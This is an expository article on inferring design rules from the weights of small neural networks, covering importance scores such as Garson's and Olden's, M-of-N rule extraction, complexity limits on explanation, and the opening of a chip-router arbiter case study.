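# Reading the Weights of Small Neural Networks to Extract Design Rules

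## What it means to read a network's weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum along. A training program gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Most people who use the network never look at its weights. Weight reading is inferring what a network does from its weights, with few or no runs of the network. Engineers who try it usually hope to find a design rule, which is a short instruction, formula or circuit that can do the job without the network.

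Smaller networks have not always been easier to read. *Experiences with ML-Driven Design* (Yin, Sethumurugan and colleagues, 2020) extracted a working rule for ordering messages inside a processor from a network of about 23,000 weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, could not fully explain a network of 432 parameters (learned numbers of any kind) in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models it released in January 2026.

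### The parts of a small network

Most of the networks that people have tried to read have a single layer of hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. One formula describes them:

y = W₂ f(W₁x + b)

A network with one hidden layer computes y = W₂f(W₁x + b), where x is the list of inputs and y is the list of outputs. W₁ is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input, so W₁x gives one weighted sum per hidden unit. The bias b adds a constant to each sum, and the activation function f then transforms each result. Two common choices for f are the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights in W₂ combine the hidden units' results into the outputs. Many networks add another bias at the output, which changes little for someone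 reading the weights.

Suppose a hidden unit in a heating controller has two inputs: the number of degrees by which a room is too cold, with a weight of 2, and the number of open windows, with a weight of −4. Its bias is −1 and its activation function is a ReLU. In a room 3 degrees too cold with one window open, the sum is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the unit outputs 1. With a second window open, the sum is −3 and the unit outputs 0. Opening a third window doesn't change the output. In a room 8 degrees too cold, however, opening the third window would reduce the output from 7 to 3. The effect of opening a window therefore depends on how cold the room is, even though the weight on windows is always −4.

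That dependence comes entirely from f. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows that without the curve, W₂(W₁x + b) multiplies out to (W₂W₁)x + W₂b, which is a network with no hidden layer. In such a linear model, raising an input always raises the output if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. A network with a curved hidden layer can compute far more, but the sign of a weight no longer guarantees the direction of its effect on the output.

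A recurrent network handles sequences, such as a series of sensor readings, by carrying its hidden units' values forward from one step to the next. These values, called the hidden state, serve as the network's memory. At step t the network computes h_t = f(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b), where h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the previous step. As the chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* in the same textbook stresses, every step uses the same weights, so the parameter count does not grow with the length of the sequence. A longer sequence does mean a longer chain of calculation, and in a run of ten steps the first input passes through W_h nine times before it can affect the final output.

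Many of these networks are controllers, also known as policies, which choose an action from the current state of a system. Engineers often train them by reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook, describe as learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In one common method, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After acting, it receives a reward r, observes the new state s′, and moves the old estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the new state, discounted by a factor γ. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network computes the estimates, and the controller takes the action with the highest one. Because no one labels the right action during training,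 the finished controller may contain a strategy that its designers had not thought of, which is much of the reason for wanting to read it.

### Weight reading and other routes to understanding

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides attempts to understand a model into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it after training. Weight reading is an attempt at transparency. Its main alternatives all require running the network.

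The simplest way to study a network is to feed in many inputs and look for a pattern in the outputs. This works on a network of any size, even one whose weights are secret, but the evidence is inductive. ARC makes the same distinction between estimates from sampled runs and "mechanistic" estimates, which are deduced from the structure of the model. A response that occurs on one input in a million will probably not appear in ten thousand runs, even though the weights that produce it are in the file.

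An observer running the network can also record its activations, the values that each hidden unit passes on. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes using these records to find earlier cases with the most similar hidden-unit values and offering those cases as the explanation, much as a doctor cites case studies. What the observer learns depends on which inputs the network was given.

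Distillation trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), to copy the network's outputs, and people then read the copy. Lipton discusses a local variant, in which a small linear model approximates the network only near one input. A copy can match the network's outputs on every test case and still compute them by different steps. Lipton warns more generally that explanations made after the fact can mislead, especially when someone has tuned them to satisfy an audience.

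Reading the weights has the advantage of covering every possible input, including those nobody has tried, but the weights don't show which inputs occur in practice. A large weight on a quantity that never varies, for example, has no effect an engineer would notice. A reading therefore produces a hypothesis, which still needs an experiment to confirm it.

### Three standards of success

People who claim to understand a network may mean very different things. The most modest claim is that they can name the inputs that matter and tell whether raising each one raises or lowers the output. An early example is ALVINN, a network from the early 1990s that steered a vehicle along public highways at up to 70 miles per hour. It had 960 camera pixels as inputs, 4 hidden units and 30 outputs, one for each steering direction, for a total of 3,960 weights excluding biases. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Artificial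 Neural Networks* prints the weights of one hidden unit as a grid of white squares (positive) and black squares (negative), and a reader can see from the output weights that this unit favours a left turn. The chapter also notes that people often find learned weights hard to interpret.

Even the sign of a weight can be misread. Lipton describes a linear model that predicts flu risk from vaccination and other inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Concluding from the sign that vaccination raises or lowers the risk of flu therefore takes further argument.

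A more demanding standard is that the rule must perform nearly as well as the network. To meet it, a rule must specify the direction of each input's effect, how the inputs combine, and which one prevails when they conflict. Engineers can test the rule by substituting it for the network and comparing the scores. The rule can pass even if it sometimes makes different choices from the network or works for different reasons, so engineers may leave out any part of the network that the rule doesn't need to score well.

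A complete account derives the network's performance from its structure and leaves out nothing important. ARC makes this precise by treating an explanation as an estimate of the network's performance, reached by reasoning from the weights without sampling. Such an estimate can be nearly worthless and still count. For example, if a network chooses among ten numbers, an analyst who has not examined any weights may estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore scores explanations in bits of information, a method it calls surprise accounting. The total includes every fact about the weights that the analyst had to check and that could easily have been otherwise, plus whatever remains surprising about the true accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it, which is roughly a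 measure of how far training narrowed down the possible weights.

This difference in standards explains part of the contrast between the 23,000-weight network and the 432-parameter one. Yin and colleagues needed a rule that worked, while ARC wanted to account for everything.

### The argument for small networks

The case for reading small networks in particular rests on four premises, which people often conflate. Yin and colleagues, for example, write that smaller networks are easier to analyse from their weights, but elsewhere they credit their own success to the network's having only one hidden layer. These are separate claims, since a small network can have several hidden layers and a large one can have just one.

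A small network has fewer parts to inspect. The best-known version of this idea is Lipton's notion of simulatability. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. This suggests that the person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thought the limits of human cognition narrowed it to within a few orders of magnitude. No type of model is automatically transparent in this sense. A deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a decision tree may be enormous while each prediction follows only one short path through it, so the work behind one prediction doesn't always grow with the size of the model. In an ordinary fully connected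 network it does, since every prediction uses every weight.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats complexity as the dominant factor in simulatability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the simulatability test by capping the depth of its decision trees.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic regressions (a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid) and neural networks with three units in the hidden layer. Participants first computed a model's output for a given input, filling in the arithmetic line by line. Then they had to give the output for a slightly altered input, with their earlier calculations in view but no blanks for redoing them. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, and people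 could no longer manage the simulation with the largest networks in the study, which had at most five inputs.

The 23,000-weight network falls far short by that measure, since a person doing one multiplication per second would need more than six hours to check a single decision. It still yielded a rule, so simulatability cannot be what made it readable. A forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, raises another objection to the definition. Anyone who could simulate a powerful game-playing search by hand could also play as well as it does, so the definition excludes every program that outperforms people, including some whose procedure people understand. The post therefore separates "decision simulatability", which means stepping through to the same output, from "theory simulatability", which concerns understanding the procedure. Extracting a design rule depends on the latter, and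 having fewer parts helps with that only indirectly, by leaving fewer places where something important could be missed.

Reading weights relies on having few layers between a weight and its effect. With one hidden layer, a signal passes through one weight, one activation function and a second weight on its way from an input to an output. Each extra layer adds another activation function and multiplies the number of possible routes. If every hidden layer has 42 units, an input can reach an output by 42 routes through one layer, 1,764 through two and 74,088 through three. ARC encounters the same growth when it checks a ReLU network one linear piece at a time, because the number of pieces rises exponentially with depth. A recurrent network also counts as deep here, even if it has few weights, and the 432-parameter network is recurrent and runs for ten steps. ARC also held that network to the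 strictest standard, so comparing it with the larger network cannot show how much of the difficulty is due to depth alone.

Reading weights also assumes that the inputs have names. Lipton calls the wider property decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He points out that anonymous or heavily engineered inputs rule it out. A weight on "cycles this message has waited" means something to an engineer before any analysis, whereas a weight on one of ALVINN's 960 pixels means very little, because a pixel's significance depends on the pixels around it. ALVINN's output weights were easy to read because each output was a steering direction. A network with ten weights and unlabelled inputs would be harder to turn into a rule than a much larger one with well-named inputs.

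The remaining premise, that a person can check the result, depends more on the person and the field than on the network. Yin and colleagues report that their method relied heavily on domain knowledge, both to judge which patterns in the weights were plausible and to choose among possible rules. In the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complains that work on verbal explanations has so far avoided the question of whether the explanations are correct, sometimes by asking people which one they prefer. Design rules can avoid this problem where a simulator exists, because anyone can run the rule and the network on the same task and compare the results. Without such a comparison, and without someone who knows the field well enough to notice when a weight has an absurd sign, a reading of even ten weights is still a guess.

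## How rules are read off weights, and what the arithmetic hides

Methods for reading the weights of a network with one hidden layer differ mainly in how they use the weights leading out of the hidden units and whether they keep minus signs. Let w_ij be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The product w_ij v_j is a path weight, which gives the strength and sign of the route from input i through hidden unit j to the output.

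### Three ways to score an input

A network with printed weights makes the methods easy to compare. csiu (2017), in *Day32*, a blog post, worked through the arithmetic for a network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output, whose weights come from a 2013 paper by O. M. Ibrahim:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 | Hidden unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x1 | −0.86 | 1.07 | −0.14 | 1.07 |
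| Weight from x2 | −6.62 | 1.51 | −5.31 | 1.34 |
| Weight from x3 | −1.73 | 1.41 | −1.42 | 0.78 |
| Weight to the output | −5.21 | 2.02 | −4.46 | 1.59 |

The simplest score is the average absolute weight. The analyst drops the minus signs and averages each input's row, which gives 0.78 for x1, 3.69 for x2 and 1.34 for x3. Shading a grid by averages like these produces a weight heat map, and Yin and colleagues drew their rule from a heat map of this kind. The calculation does not use the bottom row of the table.

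G. D. Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, asks what share of each hidden unit belongs to each input. The analyst takes the absolute path weights through a hidden unit, divides each by their total, adds up every input's shares over all the hidden units, and rescales the results to sum to 100%:

score of input i = Σ_j ( |w_ij v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj v_j| )

The path weights through hidden unit 1 are 4.48 for x1, 34.46 for x2 and 9.03 for x3. They total 47.97, so x2's share of that unit is 72%. Its share over all four units is 57%.

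The output weight v_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this formula, so it cancels, and the score depends only on the incoming weights. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of biomass processing, uses a different version. It computes the shares from the incoming weights and then multiplies each share by |v_j|, so that hidden units with a strong effect on the output count for more. On csiu's network, this version raises x2's importance from 57% to 65%. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*, from 2026, gives a third formula under Garson's name, with squared weights and no output weights. Anyone comparing two published "Garson importances" should first check that they come from the same formula.

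Olden's connection-weight method, which Julian Olden and Donald Jackson introduced in 2002, keeps the signs and simply adds up the path weights:

score of input i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

For x1 the sum is 4.48 + 2.15 + 0.62 + 1.69 = 8.94. The scores for x2 and x3 are 63.30 and 19.46. Expressed as percentages, the four calculations give:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute weight | 13% | 64% | 23% |
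| Garson, as csiu computed it | 18% | 57% | 25% |
| Garson, with output weights kept | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| Olden | 10% | 69% | 21% |

The ranking is the same every time, but this network is an unusually easy case. All twelve of its path weights are positive, so dropping the signs loses nothing. Even here, the incoming weights alone would mislead a reader about the direction of an effect. The weight of −6.62 from x2 to hidden unit 1 looks like strong suppression, but that unit's output weight is −5.21, so their product, the path weight, is +34.46.

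Other networks mix positive and negative paths. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, a chemistry paper from October 2025, trained a network to estimate the concentration of one chemical, 2-nitrophenol, in a mixture with a close relative, 4-nitrophenol. The inputs are two peaks in an electrical current, one for each chemical. Garson's method ranked the 2-nitrophenol peak as the more important input. In the printed weights, every path from the 2-nitrophenol peak through the first three hidden units is positive, and every path from the 4-nitrophenol peak through them is negative. In hidden unit 1, the path weights are (−1.511)(−0.271) = +0.41 for 2-nitrophenol and (2.358)(−0.271) = −0.64 for 4-nitrophenol. Through those units, the network subtracts the second signal from the first, perhaps to correct for overlap between the peaks. An engineer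 could build a correction like that into a formula, but could not find it from a list of importances that leaves out the signs.

### When large weights cancel

Dropping the signs can also put the inputs in the wrong order. Consider a network with two inputs, A and B, and two hidden units with no bias and no activation function. Input A has a weight of +2 to both units. Input B has weights of +0.5 and −0.5. The output weights are +1 and −1, so the network computes:

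y = (2A + 0.5B) − (2A − 0.5B) = B

The output equals B, whatever A is. But the average absolute weight is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so A would be the darkest square on a heat map. Both versions of Garson's algorithm give A 80% of the importance and B 20%. Olden's sums correctly give (2)(1) + (2)(−1) = 0 for A and (0.5)(1) + (−0.5)(−1) = 1 for B.

Olden's method is right for any linear network, because the summed path weights are the network's coefficients. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes the same point by reading each variable's contribution directly from the coefficients of a linear two-layer network.

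The guarantee disappears once the hidden units are ReLUs. With the same weights, the network becomes:

y = relu(2A + 0.5B) − relu(2A − 0.5B)

When A and B are both 1, the hidden units output 2.5 and 1.5, and y is 1, as before. Changing A to −1 makes both sums negative, so both units output 0 and y is 0. If A is 0 and B is still 1, only one unit is on and y is 0.5. Input A now acts as a switch that passes B through unchanged when A is well above zero and blocks it when A is well below zero. Olden's score for A is still 0, although A determines whether B affects y. The heat map's dark square for A is a better guide than the signed sum, but it doesn't show that A works as a switch.

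Calculus explains the failure. The effect of a small change in input i is:

∂y/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j f′(z_j) w_ij

where z_j is the weighted sum inside hidden unit j and f′ is the slope of the activation function at that point. Olden's score is this expression with every slope set to 1. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the score describes the network correctly only where all the hidden units are on at once, and some networks never reach such a state. A sigmoid's slope varies smoothly, and the score is then reliable to the extent that the hidden units have similar slopes on the inputs that matter.

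An analyst can avoid the approximation by computing the slopes directly. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) describes a software package that calculates these partial derivatives and uses them to measure how much each variable matters and in what way. But the slopes depend on the inputs, so the analyst has to supply data and run the network, which removes some of the appeal of reading weights.

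### Rescaling, units and correlated inputs

Cancellation distorts the relation between incoming and outgoing weights. Weight sizes can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to how the paths combine.

For a ReLU, relu(10z) = 10 relu(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 doesn't change the network's behaviour. Suppose hidden unit 1 has weights of 3 from A and 1 from B, hidden unit 2 has weights of 1 from A and 2 from B, and both output weights are 1. The average absolute weight is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. After rescaling unit 2, its incoming weights are 10 and 20, and the averages become 6.5 for A and 10.5 for B. B now has the larger average on the heat map, even though the network computes the same function.

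This doesn't change the path weights, because each product contains one factor of 10 and one of 1/10, so Olden's scores remain 4 and 3. Garson's algorithm as csiu computed it is also unaffected, because it uses only each input's share within a hidden unit. In the version that keeps the output weights, however, A's score rises from 54% to 71%. Training methods that penalize large weights reduce the problem, since they discourage a unit from having huge incoming weights and a tiny outgoing one, but someone who has only the weight file may not know how the network was trained.

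Sigmoid units don't allow exact rescaling, but they do allow a change of sign. Because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and output weight changes the network's output only by a constant, which the output bias can absorb. Two networks that compute the same function may therefore have opposite colours in every square belonging to that unit.

Measurement units matter just as much. A wind-turbine controller might take as inputs the rotor speed, from 0 to 1,500 revolutions per minute, and a brake flag (1 for on, 0 for off). Suppose that in one hidden unit the weight on speed is 0.01 and the weight on the flag is 2. On a heat map the flag looks 200 times as important, but speed can change the unit's sum by 15 and the flag by only 2. If the engineers had recorded speed in revolutions per second, the equivalent weight would have been 0.6. Olden's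 path weights are distorted in the same way. The usual remedy is to put all inputs on a common scale before training, or to multiply each weight by the range or standard deviation of its input afterwards. These values have to come from the data, since they are seldom stored in the weight file.

Correlated inputs are harder to deal with. Lipton's flu model already showed that the sign of a weight can depend on which other inputs a model includes. When two inputs are nearly the same, the data hardly constrain how the weight is divided between them. Suppose a linear controller should output 3 times the temperature plus 2 times the humidity, and it has two thermometers that always agree. Any pair of thermometer weights that sums to 3 fits the training data perfectly:

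| Weight on thermometer 1 | Weight on thermometer 2 | Largest weight in the network | Temperature part of the output if the room is at 20° and thermometer 2 fails at 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Thermometer 1 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Humidity | 30 |
| 0 | 3 | Thermometer 2 | 0 |
| 10 | −7 | Thermometer 1 | 200 |

A penalty on large weights favours the even split, which makes humidity look like the most important input. Without the penalty, the split depends largely on the initial weights. From the bottom row, an engineer might conclude that the controller compares the two thermometers, or that a high reading on the second one lowers the output. Neither conclusion would explain the controller's behaviour as long as the thermometers agree. But once one fails, the four networks behave very differently, so the split does show how a network would respond to situations that were not in the training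 data.

A sensible precaution is to train the same network several times and trust only the patterns that recur. Ranking methods have a reputation for unstable results, and de Oña and Garrido proposed a way to handle this in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*. They also noted that researchers had not agreed on the methods themselves.

### Testing Garson's method against Olden's

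Comparing such methods fairly requires data for which the right answer is known. A 2003 review in the journal *Ecological Modelling* compared eight ways of estimating the importance of variables, including ones that perturb an input, remove it or calculate partial derivatives. It used a real ecological dataset, so nobody knew how important each variable was. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated artificial data with numerical relationships they had chosen, so they could check each method's ranking of the variables against the true one.

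Olden's connection-weight method ranked the variables most accurately. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true rankings, and it was the only method that consistently put all the variables in the right order. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Some identified the first few important variables, and some identified none. Garson's algorithm scored lowest, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

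One of the people who ran the test had proposed the winning method, and the choice of artificial relationships matters a great deal. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most comparisons of this kind had serious flaws, including a reliance on data with linear or nearly linear relationships. In Fischer's own simulations, Garson's method beat Olden's on every sample. Giam and Olden replied the same year that they could not confirm Fischer's findings. They concluded that neither method measures a variable's importance entirely faithfully, partly because the effects of the weights depend on the biases, which both methods leave out.

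The two simulations may disagree because each method suits a different sort of function. If raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction, the signed sum works well, and dropping the signs throws away useful information. A function that goes down and then up again is another matter. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The incoming weights are +1 and −1, and both output weights are +1. Olden's score for x is therefore 0, though x is the only thing that affects the output. If the network also had an input with a path weight of only 0.1, Olden's method would rank that input above x, while Garson's would not. A heating and cooling controller that acts when a room is either too hot or too cold has this shape, so the case is not unusual in control engineering.

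The dispute is a good reason to compute both scores. Where they agree, as in csiu's network, cancellation is probably not a problem. An input that scores high with Garson's method and near zero with Olden's may be irrelevant, like A in the linear example, or a switch, like A in the ReLU version. The scores can't distinguish these cases, but a few runs that vary that input while holding the others fixed will. The NeuralNetTools package for the statistics language R includes a function for such tests alongside the two scores. According to its guide on CRAN, R's public software archive, Garson's algorithm handles only one hidden layer and one output and doesn't show the direction of an input's effect, and users should not compare Olden scores from different models.

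### Turning weights into M-of-N rules

A ranking of inputs is not yet a design rule, because it doesn't specify how the inputs combine or how much evidence triggers an action. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, developed a procedure that supplies both, at least for networks whose hidden units behave like yes-or-no tests.

Towell and Shavlik built their networks from a rough set of expert rules instead of starting from random weights. A program called KBANN translated the rules into a network, with one unit for each conclusion and large weights on the links that the rules called for. It added links with small weights elsewhere so that training could correct mistakes in the rules. Towell and Shavlik assumed that after training each unit would still be almost fully on or fully off, and would keep roughly its original meaning. The first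 assumption lets each unit be treated as a threshold test, which it passes when the weights on its active links add up to more than its bias. (The bias here is the threshold itself, so its sign is the reverse of the b in the formula for a hidden layer.) The second assumption lets each hidden unit be named after the conclusion it originally represented.

An obvious way to get rules from a threshold test, used by several earlier researchers, is to search for every set of links whose combined weight is enough to beat the bias. But the number of possible sets doubles with each extra link, and the results are hard to read. Towell and Shavlik mention a medical network for which this kind of search produced more than 400 rules for one of its 23 outputs, even with a limit of four conditions per rule. They noticed that such lists often followed a simpler pattern. If B, C and D have equal weights and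 E has the same weight with a minus sign, four rules can be replaced by one, "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold, then A".

The resulting algorithm, called M-of-N, looks for that pattern directly in six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, repeatedly merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that cannot tip the unit over its threshold, and also groups that never make a difference to the unit on any training example.
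4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, with a steeper activation function that makes each unit more like a switch.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify the rule until no weights are left in it.

One of their examples has seven links, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. The algorithm discards the four light links and returns a rule that requires two of the three heavy conditions. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, and two heavy links add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between 10.5 and 12.2, the light links can never change the outcome, and "2 of 3" reproduces the unit exactly. With a threshold of 9, the rule would be different, because one heavy link and three light ones would be enough. The rule therefore depends as much on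 the bias, which sets the threshold, as on the weights, but heat maps usually leave the bias out.

The last step can turn one weighted rule into several plain ones. Suppose A holds when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Two of the first group are enough, since 2 × 5.1 = 10.2. One of the first group needs two of the second, because 5.1 + 3.5 is only 8.6. All three of the second group are also enough, since 3 × 3.5 = 10.5. If a rule would split into more than five plain rules, the algorithm leaves it in its weighted form.

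This design avoids some of the problems with heat maps. Every condition is 0 or 1, so measurement units can't distort the weights. The threshold test compares a unit's weights only with each other and with that unit's bias. Towell and Shavlik also applied a mild penalty on large weights during training, following Geoffrey Hinton's advice on making networks easier to interpret. Correlated inputs remain a problem, and the method doesn't rely on weights alone, since steps 3 and 4 use the training examples.

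The main tests came from molecular biology. One task was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell begins reading a gene. Each example was a sequence of 57 DNA letters, encoded as 228 inputs. There were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The experts' original rules were right only half the time because they never recognized a promoter. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples for this task. They repeated a tenfold cross-validation ten times, each time testing the networks and rules on examples withheld from training.

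On promoters, the M-of-N rules did not differ significantly from the networks in accuracy, and they significantly outperformed the rules from every other method in the comparison. On splice junctions, the rules did better than the networks on unseen examples, but not significantly. A program that searched for sets of links, as the earlier researchers had, did worse on both tasks and needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions.

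Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, meaning how often the rules gave the same answer as the network on the training examples:

| | M-of-N rules | Rules from searching sets of links |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, all examples | 99% | 87% |
| Promoters, when the network was wrong | 10% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, all examples | 93% | 86% |
| Splice junctions, when the network was wrong | 31% | 38% |

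The M-of-N rules rarely copied the network's mistakes. This is an advantage for someone who wants a design rule, but a serious weakness for someone who wants to predict when the network will fail, and a fidelity of 99% would not reveal it. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction removing low-weight links that had picked up chance patterns in the training data. Tests on small artificial puzzles with known answers supported this explanation. In all but one of the cases where the network could learn the answer, the M-of-N rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every example correctly.

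The promoter rules were also short enough to yield a biological conclusion. The experts had believed that promoter activity depended partly on the twist of the DNA helix, and had included this condition in their rules. The rules extracted after training left it out, as did the rules from some of the other methods. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the bases outside two key regions matter less than the experts had thought. They described their rules as "somewhat murky", but a person could read them, which was hardly possible with the network's 3,000 links.

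The method suits only some networks and tasks. Towell and Shavlik say its main limitation is that the network must be comprehensible before training, and they warn that training can change a unit's meaning until its label no longer fits. They also suspect that M-of-N rules suit promoters unusually well, because a protein can bind to DNA at several possible sites and needs only enough of them. A controller that balances continuous quantities, such as speed and distance, has no natural set of conditions to count.

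### How hard explanation is in theory

Whether any procedure could explain every network efficiently is a mathematical question. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats explanations as answers to precise questions about a model's individual decisions, and measures how the work of answering them grows with the size of the model. The models studied take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer.

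If a network approves or rejects loan applications, for example, an applicant could ask for the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision. A "sufficient reason" is a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the decision, however the remaining questions are answered, and one may want to check a proposed reason or find the shortest one. One may also fix some answers and count how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, perceptrons (networks with no hidden layer) and multilayer ReLU networks:

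| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the approvals | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

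"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems.

If a perceptron's inputs are all 0 or 1, its weights can be used to explain a decision exactly. For example, with weights of 5, 3 and −2, a bias of −4, and inputs of 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, so the answer is yes. Each input supports that answer by its weight if the input is 1 and by minus its weight if the input is 0, so the three supports are 5, 3 and 2. Flipping inputs in order of support, largest first, reverses the decision with the fewest changes. In this case, flipping the first input is enough,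 because it lowers the sum to −1. Ranking inputs by support also gives the shortest sufficient reason for the decision. Counting how many possible inputs get a yes is hard even for a perceptron. Barceló and colleagues show that this count can be approximated efficiently for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

The method fails when there is a hidden layer because the effect of one flip can depend on another. Barceló and colleagues prove how hard the problem can become by building logic gates from ReLU units. With inputs of 0 or 1, relu(1 − x) computes "not x", and relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". Units like these can reproduce any logical formula in a network of similar size. Counting the inputs for which such a network outputs yes is then the same as counting the formula's solutions. Similar constructions establish the other hardness results,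 and all of them need only a small, fixed number of layers.

The standard classes therefore don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues found a difference using a finer theory called parameterized complexity. Assuming a certain hierarchy of problems in that theory does not collapse, they proved that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided the weights do not have too many digits. The result agrees with the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret, but it doesn't separate one hidden layer from two or three, the range that matters for most attempts to read weights.

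The hardness results describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so they don't show that any particular small network is hard to analyze. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has only 1,048,576 possible inputs. A computer that evaluates a million of them per second can try them all and answer every question in the table for a given decision within seconds, however complicated the weights are. The promoter network has 57 positions with four possible letters each, which allow about 2 × 10³⁴ sequences, too many to try. Yet it has far fewer links than the network of Yin and colleagues has weights, so whether a network is small enough for this method depends heavily on its number of inputs. Having few hidden units also makes a ReLU network easier to analyze, because 10 units allow at most 1,024 combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula.

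The results also concern the worst case, in which a network encodes a hard logic problem. There is no particular reason to expect this of a network trained to recognize promoters or steer a vehicle. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice. They also do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, since interpretability depends on people as well as on computation. For most of their questions, a perceptron with 10,000 inputs would count as easy to explain, even though its shortest sufficient reason might contain thousands of items.

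If the standard assumptions hold, the hardness results rule out an efficient procedure that answers these questions exactly for every multilayer network. An extraction method must therefore be slow on some networks, give approximate answers, or work only on networks of a special kind. Towell and Shavlik accepted the last two limitations, and an engineer who needs only a rule that scores well can often accept them too.

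## A chip network arbiter designed from a heat map

A large processor chip contains dozens of cores, caches and memory controllers, which exchange messages through a small network of routers. In a grid, or mesh, a router has ports facing north, south, east and west, and at least one more for the core beside it. Messages wait in buffers at the input ports until the router can forward them. When several messages need the same output port, a circuit called an arbiter chooses which one goes first. Yin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the chip maker AMD, trained a neural network to make this choice, studied its weights and designed a new arbiter from what they found.

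Designing an arbiter by intuition is difficult because a sensible decision at one router can cause congestion at another many cycles later. A message also passes through many arbiters, so it is hard to tell which of them slowed a program down.

### Why routers cannot simply send the oldest message first

The simplest arbiters are round-robin, giving each input port a turn in rotation. This is fair at any one router but very unfair across the chip. In *Probabilistic Distance-based Arbitration*, Lee, Kim and colleagues consider a row of eight processors in which seven send messages to the one at the end. The last router before the destination divides its output equally between its own processor and all the traffic from farther back, so the nearest processor gets 1/2 of the bandwidth. The next one gets half of the remainder, or 1/4, and so on down the row. The two farthest processors get 1/64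 each, which is 1/32 of the nearest one's share.

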